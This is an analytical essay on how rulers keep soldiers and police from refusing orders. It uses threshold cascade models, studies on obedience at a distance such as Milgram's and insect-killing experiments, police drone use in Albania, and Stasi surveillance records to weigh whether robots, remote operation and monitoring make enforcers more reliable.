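When a ruler gives posts to relatives, other officers lose the chance to hold them. In a hypothetical army, 5% of companies are instigators, 20% would never refuse orders, and the rest will refuse once the share of the force already refusing reaches their threshold, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If r is the share refusing, the share willing to refuse is F(r) = 0.05 + 0.75r, and the cascade stops at 20% of the force. If the ruler turns a random tenth of the companies into perfect loyalists, and captains include them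 when judging what share of the force is refusing, the cascade stops at 14%.

If the favouritism angers the other companies enough to double the share of instigators among them, from 5% to 10%, the cascade reaches 28% instead, assuming the new instigators would otherwise never have refused. The ruler is then worse off than with no loyalists. The break-even point is about 7%, so about two more instigators per hundred of these companies are enough to cancel the benefit of having loyalists.

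In practice, rulers who guard against coups seem to run other risks. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) found that African states with more counterweights to the army had a significantly higher risk of civil conflict. McLauchlin, as quoted by Inkstick, concludes that personalist rulers are especially prone to rebellions by splinters of their own armies.

Machines have no ethnicity, so a ruler who buys them need not humiliate one group by promoting another. But soldiers who go unpaid while the ruler spends the budget on a guard may still resent it, whether it consists of his relatives or of robots. They would also notice if the machines were there to watch them. In Dworschak's terms, the same robots could be specialists when used against the crowd and a counterweight when stationed outside the barracks, with opposite effects on the army's loyalty.

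Machines could also weaken the ruler's hold on the favoured group. A stacked army pays thousands of families, which gives them a reason to want the ruler to survive. If 50 operators replaced 500 guardsmen, 450 of those families would lose that reason. Assad lost much of the Alawites' support by letting their pay become worthless, and a ruler who replaced loyalists with robots might do the same by abolishing their jobs. Replacing soldiers who don't belong to the group would be safer, but they are also the most likely to take it as an insult.

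### Where the comparison with machines fails

The corruption that emptied Syrian outposts could also damage an automated force, even though robots don't desert when their pay becomes worthless. Officers who sold exemptions from service could sell batteries and spare parts instead, and a fleet of 1,000 machines might have only 400 that worked. The ruler could detect this more easily than a loss of morale, by ordering every machine to drive across a yard.

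Loyalists can also change their minds. On the morning of 8 December, a rebel woke an Alawite soldier of the 101st Brigade, told him that Assad had fled and asked whether he wanted to work with them. Within minutes the soldier had taken his rifle and climbed onto the back of the rebel's motorcycle. Nobody can persuade a machine to switch sides like this, but anyone who captures one with working controls may be able to use it.

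Jamming threatens machines more than soldiers, who can keep fighting without a radio if they know what to do. Some Syrian officers claimed that British and French forces had jammed their network, though this is unconfirmed. Iran's government reportedly used military-grade jamming against Starlink, the satellite service that some protesters relied on. Ukraine uses Starlink to steer ground robots. If a ruler's own robots depended on it, jamming it around a crowd would risk losing control of the robots there.

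Ethnically stacked units and automated forces can both fail all at once. If ten loyal units each independently had a 5% chance of failing in a crisis, the chance that all ten failed would be about one in ten trillion. If they all depended on the same thing and failed together, it would be 5%. Assad's guards all depended on the condition of one community and its faith in foreign help. Machines might share a software update, a satellite link or a password. A ruler could reduce this risk by using different suppliers and networks, just as he could recruit guards from several groups, but he would then need more people he trusted.

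Human loyalists have an advantage over machines because they may fight on for their own sake. After the American invasion of Iraq, the dismissal of Saddam's officers helped motivate a Sunni insurgency, even though he had already lost power. Robots have no stake in the old order and would be just as useful to a new government.

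## Whether distance makes enforcers more willing to use force

Rulers who build loyalist units choose enforcers for who they are, but they could also try to make enforcers more reliable by moving them away from the crowd. Most police and military robots still have a human operator, who works at a distance. If people who would not shoot into a crowd from ten metres away would do it from a room across the city, remotely operated machines would be much closer to a force that never refuses orders.

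### What changes for the operator

Fear drove many of Koehler's Syrian deserters to leave, but an operator whom no crowd can reach has much less to fear than a soldier in the street. Mutineers would also find operators harder to intimidate than the soldiers in Petrograd's barracks in 1917.

The operator sees the crowd on a screen, often from above, which makes it hard to recognise a neighbour. Responsibility is also easier to pass on. One person may steer the machine while another picks the target and a third gives permission to fire, so each can feel that somebody else did the harm.

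Protesters also lose the chance to win soldiers over in person. The young Muscovites who befriended tank crews in 1991 could not have befriended a crew in a locked building that way, though they might still have reached its members by phone or through their families.

Operators who feel less fear and guilt should have a higher threshold for refusing. Losing contact with protesters should also make a first refusal less likely, since some of the soldiers who refuse first do so because of someone they met in the street.

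### Milgram's experiments

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who ran experiments in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University. Volunteers believed they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was playing a part and received no shocks.

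Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment. The table gives the number of people who went all the way to 450 volts in nine of them, as compiled in *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014).

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, does not cry out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in another room, cries out | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
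| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Experimenter leaves a phone number and goes away | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Experimenter goes away and leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Two fellow participants refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |

In Milgram's obedience experiments, obedience fell from 63% to 40% when the learner moved from the next room into the same one. Hearing the learner cry out through the wall made almost no difference, so a microphone on a police robot might do little to restrain its operator. Obedience was highest when participants only read out the questions and somebody else gave the shocks. Remote operation creates many similar jobs, such as watching a map or clearing a radio channel.

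Obedience in the table also dropped to 23% when the experimenter went away and left a phone number. An operator ten kilometres from the crowd may have a supervisor two metres away, whereas a company in a side street may be out of its general's sight. Remote crews might therefore obey mainly because their supervisors are close by, and a ruler who let them work unsupervised could lose much of that obedience.

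Fellow participants made the most difference. When two others, both working for Milgram, refused to continue, only 10% of participants went to the end. That was a fall of 53 percentage points, compared with 23 points when the learner was in the room. This result is the closest these experiments come to a cascade, and it happened with the victim out of sight. Operators who share a control room are easier to guard, but if two of ten take their hands off the controls, the other eight will notice, which makes refusal easier to copy.

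Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 versions of Milgram's experiment together, covering 740 people, and found that all these influences still had a statistically significant effect. But Milgram had not planned the versions as a systematic comparison, and tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script.

### Whether Milgram's participants believed in the shocks

The most important criticism for the effect of distance is that many participants may have suspected a trick. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant to show that in 18 of the 23 versions, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. In a separate study of interviews recorded after the sessions, described by the British Psychological Society,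 72% of the obedient participants said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed.

Part of the apparent effect of distance in Milgram's experiments may have been an effect of disbelief, because it is easier to doubt the pain of someone behind a wall than of someone whose hand you are holding down. However, researchers replying in Scientific American point out that participants overwhelmingly told Milgram they had believed the shocks were real, and that many were visibly distressed. Some may have looked for reasons to doubt only after they had obeyed. Real operators watching gas drift across a screen could likewise decide that nobody was badly hurt.

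*Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) argues that Milgram staged and edited his evidence to tell a story of blind obedience, but accepts that his experiments show the influence of the situation.

Ethics rules now prevent a full repeat of Milgram's obedience experiment, so researchers use shorter or simulated versions. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports a version that stopped at 150 volts, with the learner behind a wall. In the standard role, 36 of 40 people pressed every switch, compared with 31 of the 40 who had first spent time teaching the learner. That difference could be chance, though the teachers also needed more prompting to continue. The results hint that a local police officer who knows the people in a crowd might be more reluctant to use force than an operator who has never met them.

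*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) used a computer-generated learner. Six of the 23 participants who could see and hear her stopped early. None of the 11 who communicated with her only by text stopped early. If seeing her made no difference, there would be about an 8% chance that all six were in the larger group, so this is weak evidence that seeing the victim encourages refusal.

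Grzyb and Dolinski also review the idea that people obeyed because they dreaded defying the experimenter face to face. In the versions where participants could stop without confronting the experimenter, an average of 11% went to the end, compared with 55% where they could not. Remote operators might avoid a confrontation more easily than soldiers, because they can blame a weak signal or a flat battery, at least until someone checks the machine's records.

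### Killing insects by remote control

Milgram changed several things at once when he moved the learner. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes an experiment in which Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2017) tried to isolate distance. They asked 317 students to test a machine that appeared to grind up ladybirds, though it killed none. Each student received ten insects, was told to kill at least two and could choose to kill more. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others saw and heard it over a video link from another room.

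The students in the other room killed more, but how far away they thought the machine was made no significant difference. Rutchick said in CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) that he was surprised to find so little difference between students who believed the machine was in California, where they were, and those who believed it was in Virginia. If the same is true of operators, a ruler gains something by moving them off the street but little more by moving them to another province.

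When some of the same researchers repeated the experiment, the difference in killing was too small to be statistically clear. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 205 students. Those in the same room as the insects killed an average of 4.37 beyond the required two, and those in another room killed 4.96. The uncertainty range runs from a slight decrease in killing with distance to a moderate increase. The remote students felt less bad about the killing, scoring 5.06 for negative feelings on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.91 for those in the same room.

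The 2017 experiment had found the reverse, a clear difference in killing but not in feelings. Katz and colleagues suggest that distance softens people's feelings and so makes them kill more. Their data fit this explanation, but the students rated their feelings only after finishing, so those who killed more may have played down how bad they felt.

Neither experiment measured refusal, which is their main weakness from a ruler's point of view. The students chose how many extra insects to kill, and nobody ordered them to kill all ten. The comparison also leaves out the four of 219 recruits in the 2026 experiment who left before the killing began, although they most resemble soldiers refusing an order.

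In a test by Federica Alfeo and colleagues, 46 participants saw a simulated scene in which they could pull a lever to sacrifice one person and save five. Only the visible distance to the victim changed. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that people were less willing to sacrifice a victim who looked closer. The choices were imaginary, but they suggest that how close a person looks on camera may matter as much as where the operator sits.

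Some evidence also suggests that people still feel responsible when they follow orders. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023), people were more willing to shred insects when an experimenter demanded it than when he reminded them that they were free to choose. Those who complied still reported feeling responsible. Similarly, an operator may be more willing to use force under orders but no less troubled by it later.

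### Grossman's claims about killing in war

*On Killing* (1995), by the former US Army officer Dave Grossman, makes the most influential argument about distance. Grossman wrote that most people have a strong resistance to killing, which is greatest in hand-to-hand fighting and weakens as the range increases. He said he had found no case of anyone refusing to kill from the distance of a bomber crew or an artillery battery.

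Grossman relied heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who claimed that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in combat in the Second World War. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported finding no sign that Marshall had gathered the data for this figure. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian officers completed during the war and found no widespread failure to fire. Grossman has defended Marshall, arguing that evidence from other wars supports the claim.

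Even if Marshall's figure were right, it would barely test the claim about distance, because it concerns how many men fired, not how far away their targets were. Marshall also thought that soldiers fired more readily when a leader was close by or when they worked a machine gun as a team. That fits Milgram's finding about the experimenter's presence better than the idea that distance from a target makes people more willing to fire.

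Some people have since refused to kill from a distance. In 2003, 27 serving and former Israeli air force pilots signed a letter refusing to take part in strikes on Palestinian population centres. They were a small minority of the country's pilots, so Grossman may still be right that such refusals are rare.

### Drone crews who watch their targets

A bomber crew may never see the people it kills, but a drone crew can follow a man for weeks, see him play with his children, and keep the camera on the scene after the missile lands. Katz and colleagues note that long surveillance might change how an operator sees an enemy, as the operator gets to know the target's family and routines. A good camera may therefore restore some of the closeness that distance removed.

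Estimates of how much drone work harms crews differ. Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% had symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with the usual estimates of 10% to 18% for troops returning from deployment. But Otto and Webber (2013) found that drone pilots had about as many mental health problems as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences such as age and time in service. Drone crews also work long shifts, so not all of their distress comes from killing.

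Operators' distress matters to a ruler only if it leads them to stop. In 2015 four former members of the US drone programme, including the sensor operator Brandon Bryant, wrote an open letter to President Obama calling for an end to the strikes. Their letter shows that distance does not always protect an operator's conscience, but they had worked for years and left the service before they wrote it. An uprising may be over in a week. If revulsion takes months to build, a ruler can replace the operators who leave one at a time, and their colleagues may never learn why they left.

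The foreigners those crews watched were also very different from a crowd in the operator's own capital. The closest precedents for killing fellow citizens from a distance involve pilots and artillery crews. On 21 February 2011, two Libyan air force colonels flew their jets to Malta and said they had been ordered to bomb protesters in Benghazi. In Syria, however, aircrews and gunners bombarded their own cities for years while tens of thousands of men deserted from the infantry.

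Syria is the stronger evidence that distance helps a ruler, but other factors seriously confound the comparison. By the time the bombing became heavy, the crews' targets included armed rebels. The government could also choose its aircrews much more carefully than its conscripts. The Libyan colonels had a means of escape that an operator in a guarded room would lack.

### Tear gas from police drones

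Police have so far used drones against crowds mainly to watch them and to drop tear gas. On 28 November 2026, Albania's Independence Day, thousands of people gathered in Tirana to demand that Prime Minister Edi Rama resign. Some threw stones and petrol bombs. Police responded with water cannon, ordinary gas grenades and, for the first time in the country, drones carrying tear gas, according to *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation* (Sula, 2026).

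Militarnyi's *Albanian Police Use Drones to Disperse Anti-Government Protests* (2026) cites a journalist who saw each drone drop six canisters on the crowd, fly to the roof of a ministry, pick up six more and return. The people reloading the drones were presumably close enough to hear the crowd but out of its reach. Hospitals treated 61 people after the clashes, though it is unclear how many the drones had hurt. Protesters marched on the government building again the next day.

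The early reports relied partly on videos from social media, and according to one that Pressorg24's *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом* (2026) republished on 29 November, officials had not yet confirmed the use of drones. None of the reports mentions an operator refusing. That is little evidence that distance made operators more willing to use force, because reporters rarely get to see the operators, and the police on the ground were also willing to use tear gas.

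Israeli forces used drones this way before Albania did, dropping tear gas on Palestinians protesting at the Gaza border in 2018. Police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to farmers marching on Delhi in February 2024. The protesters in India and Albania, unlike those in Gaza, were the operators' fellow citizens, but tear gas is a weapon that police around the world use routinely. None of these cases shows what operators would do if a ruler ordered them to kill people from their own country.

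### Which way the evidence leans

For short, non-lethal tasks, distance probably makes enforcers more willing to act. The operator is safe, the victims are small figures on a screen, and the job ends before the operator comes to recognize anyone. The effect may be small, since most police will fire tear gas in person anyway. A ruler might benefit more from keeping human units away from protesters, who could talk to them.

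The evidence also leans toward distance making enforcers more willing to carry out a single lethal strike, but much less firmly. Milgram's results and the Syrian bombing support this, the repeat of the insect experiment is inconclusive, and the Libyan colonels show that some people will refuse even from the air. If operators had to watch the same crowd closely for days and repeatedly kill people in it, the effect of distance could shrink or disappear. In either case, Milgram's figures suggest that colleagues who refuse would influence an operator more than distance from the crowd.

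A better experiment would use serving or former police officers and measure refusal directly. Researchers could adapt the procedure in *When the brain says “No!”*, in which participants are ordered to give a consenting person real but mildly painful shocks. Half the officers would sit beside that person and half would work over a video link. Within each group, some would have a supervisor in the room, and some would see two colleagues refuse. Some of the remote officers would also spend an hour watching the person before the first order.

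If 20% of officers refused in the same room and 10% refused remotely, researchers would need about 200 officers in each of those two groups to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The experiment could not involve killing, so to study lethal orders, historians would have to find days when a government gave the same order to remote crews and to soldiers in the street, and compare how many of each refused.

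## Watching soldiers and police for signs of disloyalty

Participants in Milgram's experiments were much less obedient when the experimenter left the room. Rulers have long tried to keep an observer in every barracks, partly because people obey more when watched and partly to learn who would refuse orders before an uprising begins. A ruler who monitored soldiers well might prevent a cascade without buying any machines, or learn which units to replace with machines.

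### How surveillance moves the threshold curve

Surveillance can remove the soldiers who would refuse first. In the disloyal army of 1,000 companies, where F(x) = √x, dismissing the 100 companies with the lowest thresholds raises the spark needed to 1% of the remaining companies, just as automating them did. But most armies recruit replacements. If the new companies come from the same population as the old ones, the curve becomes

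F(x) = 0.1√x for x up to 1%, and 1.1√x − 0.1 above that.

This curve touches the 45-degree line at 1% but never falls below it, so any initial refusal that lasts spreads to the whole army, as it did before the purge. Ten of the 100 new companies have thresholds of 1% or less, just enough to raise refusal to the level at which the others start to join. If machines fill the vacancies instead, and captains count only human companies, the gap at the bottom of the curve remains. A purge is therefore more useful to a ruler who can automate the vacant posts, unless he can screen recruits much better than he screened their predecessors.

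Surveillance can also raise everyone's threshold by making punishment more certain. If every threshold rises by two percentage points, F(x) becomes F(x − 0.02). Suppose the first refusers go back to following their thresholds after one round. Before the increase, 5% of companies in the balanced army were instigators and every company eventually refused. Now no company refuses without a spark of at least 2%, and the cascade stops at 62% of companies. In the disloyal army, a spark slightly above 2% still leads 98% of companies to refuse.

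Even this protection fades as refusal spreads, because informers can only report a refusal and other troops have to make the arrests.

The third effect is to hide discontent. When talking is dangerous, captains conceal their doubts (preference falsification), so they think their colleagues are more loyal than they are. Suppose this adds five percentage points to every threshold in the disloyal army, so that an initial defection by 3% persuades nobody else. If a broadcast then shows the captains how many others share their doubts, the five points disappear, F returns to √x, and the same 3% spreads to everyone. The ruler would lose the whole army shortly after seeing 97% of it obey.

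### Political officers

Dictators have often placed loyalists inside ordinary units to watch the other soldiers. *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town* (Matthews 2022) describes how regimes recruit these political officers from groups they trust, train them to gather intelligence and assign them to units across the armed forces. The officers report suspicious behaviour, often through the ruling party, and the regime moves against suspects before they can act. Mozambique introduced political officers in 1978, three years after a failed coup, and then went more than 40 years without another attempt.

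Matthews tested the effect of political officers on coups in a sample of dictatorships from 1950 to 2010. He found strong evidence that they prevent coup attempts, but they were not especially useful for defeating coups already in progress. He thinks this is because they are scattered across many units and report upwards, which leaves them isolated when a coup begins. Separate armed forces under the ruler's control can fight a coup but are less likely to notice a plot.

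Political officers are probably less effective against refusals than their success against plots suggests. Plotters have to meet, recruit others and agree on a date, and an observer may overhear them. A company that refuses to fire on a crowd may not have discussed it before the order came. The weakness applies more readily to refusals, because a lone political officer can do little about a hundred armed men who have stopped obeying.

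*The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020) compared dictatorships backed by great powers between 1946 and 2010. It found that Soviet sponsorship was associated with a lower risk of collapse, but American, French and British sponsorship was not. Political officers are historically associated with communist states, so they may be part of the explanation, but Soviet clients differed from Western ones in many other ways.

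### What the Stasi learned about its own side

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, watched the country's other armed forces on a very large scale. In the 1980s about one police officer in eleven was a Stasi informer, according to *Hauptabteilung VII* (Wunschik 2009), a history of the Stasi department responsible for the police. The Stasi was investigating about one in a hundred staff of the police and related services, and about 150 people a year lost their jobs as a result.

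The Stasi investigated far fewer people in the army. The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi files with historians' notes, reports that the department watching the army had 22,585 informers in 1987, some of them outside the military. The department watched just under 300,000 soldiers and civilian staff. In 1988 it had 371 investigations of individuals and suspected groups, or about one for every 800 people.

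Much of what the Stasi found, such as theft, had little to do with loyalty, since an officer who steals may still be willing to fire on a crowd. In the early 1980s, investigations by the central police department led to criminal proceedings against about 17 interior ministry staff a year. According to Wunschik, 40% of these cases were about theft or customs offences, about 20% about treason and other crimes against the state, and 16% about fleeing the country.

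A Stasi report on 1961, also in the Stasi-Mediathek, shows how hard it was to predict who would leave. It covers the riot police, whom the government had organised after the 1953 uprising to put down unrest. Eighteen of them deserted between 1 January and 12 August. On 13 August the government began building the Berlin Wall, and 165 more deserted by the end of the year, a daily rate about fifteen times higher. All 165 were serving in or around Berlin and had a shared reason to leave and an unusually good opportunity, so the increase does not show that they copied one another.

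The Stasi's investigators thought commanders had missed obvious warnings. Of the 183 deserters, 117 were in touch with relatives in the West or elsewhere abroad, and 54 had already received disciplinary or court punishments, yet commanders still posted them to the front line. But the investigators counted these signs only among men who had left, and many who stayed probably had western relatives too. Signs of loyalty were no more reliable, since 144 of the deserters belonged to the ruling party's youth organisation. In one border brigade, half the deserters had joined only that year, mostly through a recruitment drive after 13 August, which suggests that hurried recruitment may bring in guards who later desert.

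The same report contains some evidence that soldiers persuaded one another to desert. Of 380 deserters from the army and border command, 110 left in 52 groups, so the typical group was a pair. The investigators concluded that in most groups one man had persuaded the others and planned the desertion. They may have been too ready to blame a ringleader, but groups this small fit the Syrian pattern of soldiers leaving alone or with a trusted friend better than a cascade. Other deserters got away by separating from their fellow sentry, so a partner on guard could either prevent a desertion or join it.

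In October 1989, at least 64 of the roughly 14,000 riot police refused orders to act against peaceful demonstrators, while some of their colleagues used brutal force. Surveillance may have helped keep refusals below half a percent of the force. Even so, the army stayed in its barracks and the government fell.

If commanders decide the outcome of such crises, the Stasi was also watching the wrong people. Wunschik reports that by 1988 the Stasi had no informers among the heads of the interior ministry's ten most important departments or their deputies, because it had come to rely on official cooperation with them. It told its local officers to recruit fewer informers among commanders and more among ordinary constables.

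### Why most suspects would be loyal

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when few soldiers are disloyal. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 soldiers would refuse an order to fire, and that a test classifies 90% of the refusers and 90% of the loyal soldiers correctly. It flags 90 refusers and misses 10. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 loyal soldiers, so only one flagged soldier in twelve would refuse.

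The ruler could dismiss all 1,080 suspects, but would lose more than a tenth of the force. A second, independent test would reduce the suspects to 180, of whom 81 would be refusers and 99 loyal, but 19 refusers in total would have escaped detection. Independence is hard to achieve, because two informers in the same barracks may repeat the same rumour, and two computer programs may both treat a phone call to a cousin abroad as suspicious.

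The test works better when disloyalty is common. If the ruler of the disloyal army wants to find the 200 companies with the lowest thresholds among 1,000, the same accuracy picks out 180 of them and 80 others, so more than two thirds of the suspects are correctly identified. Surveillance is therefore most precise when an army is already in deep trouble, and it mostly identifies the wrong companies in a largely loyal army, where removing a few early movers might be enough to prevent a cascade.

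### What accusations do to loyalty

Those false alarms matter more if an accusation changes the person accused. Reul and Bhavnani modelled this effect for whole populations in *How Loyalty Trials Shape Allegiance to Political Order* (2023). They use "loyalty trial" to mean anything from a court case to a public denunciation.

Each of their 1,000 simulated people has a level of private loyalty i, a level p that others perceive, and a tolerance q for disloyalty in others, all between 0 and 1. The authorities demand a loyalty of λ. One person accuses another if λ − p is greater than q, and the accused is really disloyal if i is less than λ. An accusation changes private loyalty to

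i − i(λ − i).

If the authorities demand a loyalty level of 0.6, an accusation raises an innocent person's loyalty from 0.7 to 0.77 and lowers a guilty person's from 0.5 to 0.45. This assumes that innocent people respond by trying to prove their loyalty, while guilty people stop trying.

Wrongful accusations also make everyone more tolerant of apparent disloyalty, and correct ones make everyone less tolerant. People then tend to copy those who are doing well. If the loyal do better, the population becomes more loyal and trials become less frequent. If the disloyal do better and can hide their disloyalty, it spreads in secret and eventually produces a cascade of open defection, which Reul and Bhavnani compare to the cascades in Granovetter's model.

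Two versions of the model cover East Germany between 1971 and 1989 and the Palestinian territories during the uprising of 2000 to 2004. In the East German version, the authorities demand a loyalty of 0.7 and tolerate nothing less. About 95% of people start with a private loyalty of around 0.8 but appear less loyal than they are, so the authorities accuse many loyal people. West Germany also makes disloyalty attractive. Defection cascades, and even the largest rewards or punishments the model allows the government cannot prevent it. In the Palestinian version, the authorities demand less and tolerate more, social rewards for loyalty are strong, and loyalty ends higher than it began.

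These results illustrate how the same kind of surveillance could have opposite effects, but they are weak evidence that it did. Reul and Bhavnani set the model's numbers using historical sources, knowing how each case had turned out, and they acknowledge that estimates of real disloyalty are unreliable. One of their examples also fits the model poorly. Two East German engineers asked to visit family in West Berlin, and the authorities responded by refusing them permission to travel for work. The couple applied to emigrate only after that refusal. Reul and Bhavnani class them as defectors, but they may have become disloyal because the authorities treated them as disloyal.

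The outcome for the ruler in the base-rate example depends heavily on which reaction is more common among soldiers. Suppose interrogators identify and dismiss all 90 refusers among the suspects and return the 990 loyal ones to duty. If just over 9% of those 990 are now angry enough to refuse an order, the army has more refusers than before the test. If they instead react like the innocent people in the model, the ruler benefits from both their reaction and the dismissals. Nobody seems to have measured how common each reaction is among soldiers.

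### Software in place of informers

Running informers takes many staff. Each case officer in the Stasi's central police department handled an average of eight informers. Software that read soldiers' messages and tracked their phones could monitor an entire army with far fewer people.

Monitoring more people does not by itself make the judgements more accurate. A program needs examples of soldiers who refused orders, and an army that has not yet faced an uprising has very few. It could be trained on deserters instead, but the riot police of 1961 show the risk, since it might flag everyone with relatives abroad. Soldiers who know about the monitoring will leave their phones behind when they want to talk privately, so the ruler learns less, though the soldiers also find it harder to reach colleagues in other garrisons.

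A government's announcement that it has bought such a system shows what the government hopes to do. To judge a system in use, researchers would need to know how many soldiers it flagged, what happened to them, and how many soldiers refused an order after the system had cleared them.

### Whether a smaller force is easier to watch

The Stasi's army department had 2,223 posts in 1989, one for every 135 people it watched. If automation had cut the army to 30,000 people, there could have been one post for every 13 or 14. The machines' records of what operators did would also help with surveillance.

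Small crews are harder to cover with informers than large units. If one person in eleven is an informer and they are spread at random, a company of 100 is almost certain to include one, while a crew of five has a 62% chance of including none. Putting one in every crew would mean recruiting a fifth of all operators. A ruler might use cameras and guards instead, but these are less likely to reveal what the crew says at home.

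Replacing soldiers with machines also removes the informers among the soldiers. If informers were as common as the Stasi's were in the East German police, a ruler who automated a company of 100 would lose about nine people who reported on their comrades and perhaps on friends in other companies.

When only a small share of the force is automated, surveillance and automation probably reinforce each other more than they replace each other. Surveillance helps the ruler choose which companies to automate, and machines can fill the posts of dismissed soldiers without bringing in new people who would be among the first to defect. Machines that keep obeying could also carry out punishments after human troops have begun to refuse, which would keep the remaining soldiers' thresholds for defecting high for longer.

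### Prevention or delay

A long period without refusals can't show whether surveillance has made soldiers more loyal or only quieter. Researchers could test this by studying an army that introduced political officers in some regiments years before others, and following the regiments until after the officers had left or lost their authority. If surveillance prevents refusals, the regiments that had it longest should have fewer over the whole period, but if it only delays them, those regiments should have fewer at first and then unusually many once the surveillance ends. Anonymous surveys of former soldiers could help show whether discontent had also fallen.

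The East German files may allow a more direct test of whether the Stasi could recognise people who would refuse. It investigated about 90 riot police a year out of some 14,000, so if it had picked them at random, fewer than one of the 64 who refused in October 1989 would be expected to have been under investigation that year. If the files showed that 20 of them were, the Stasi had some ability to pick out likely refusers. Wunschik notes that the department destroyed many of its older files, but most of those that survive are from the late 1980s.

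That is not enough to show that the Stasi could have prevented a cascade, because the suspects it had dismissed were no longer there to refuse. Historians would have to compare units that had lost many suspects with similar units that had lost few, on a day when both received the same order. They would also need to know whether anyone joined the first people who refused.
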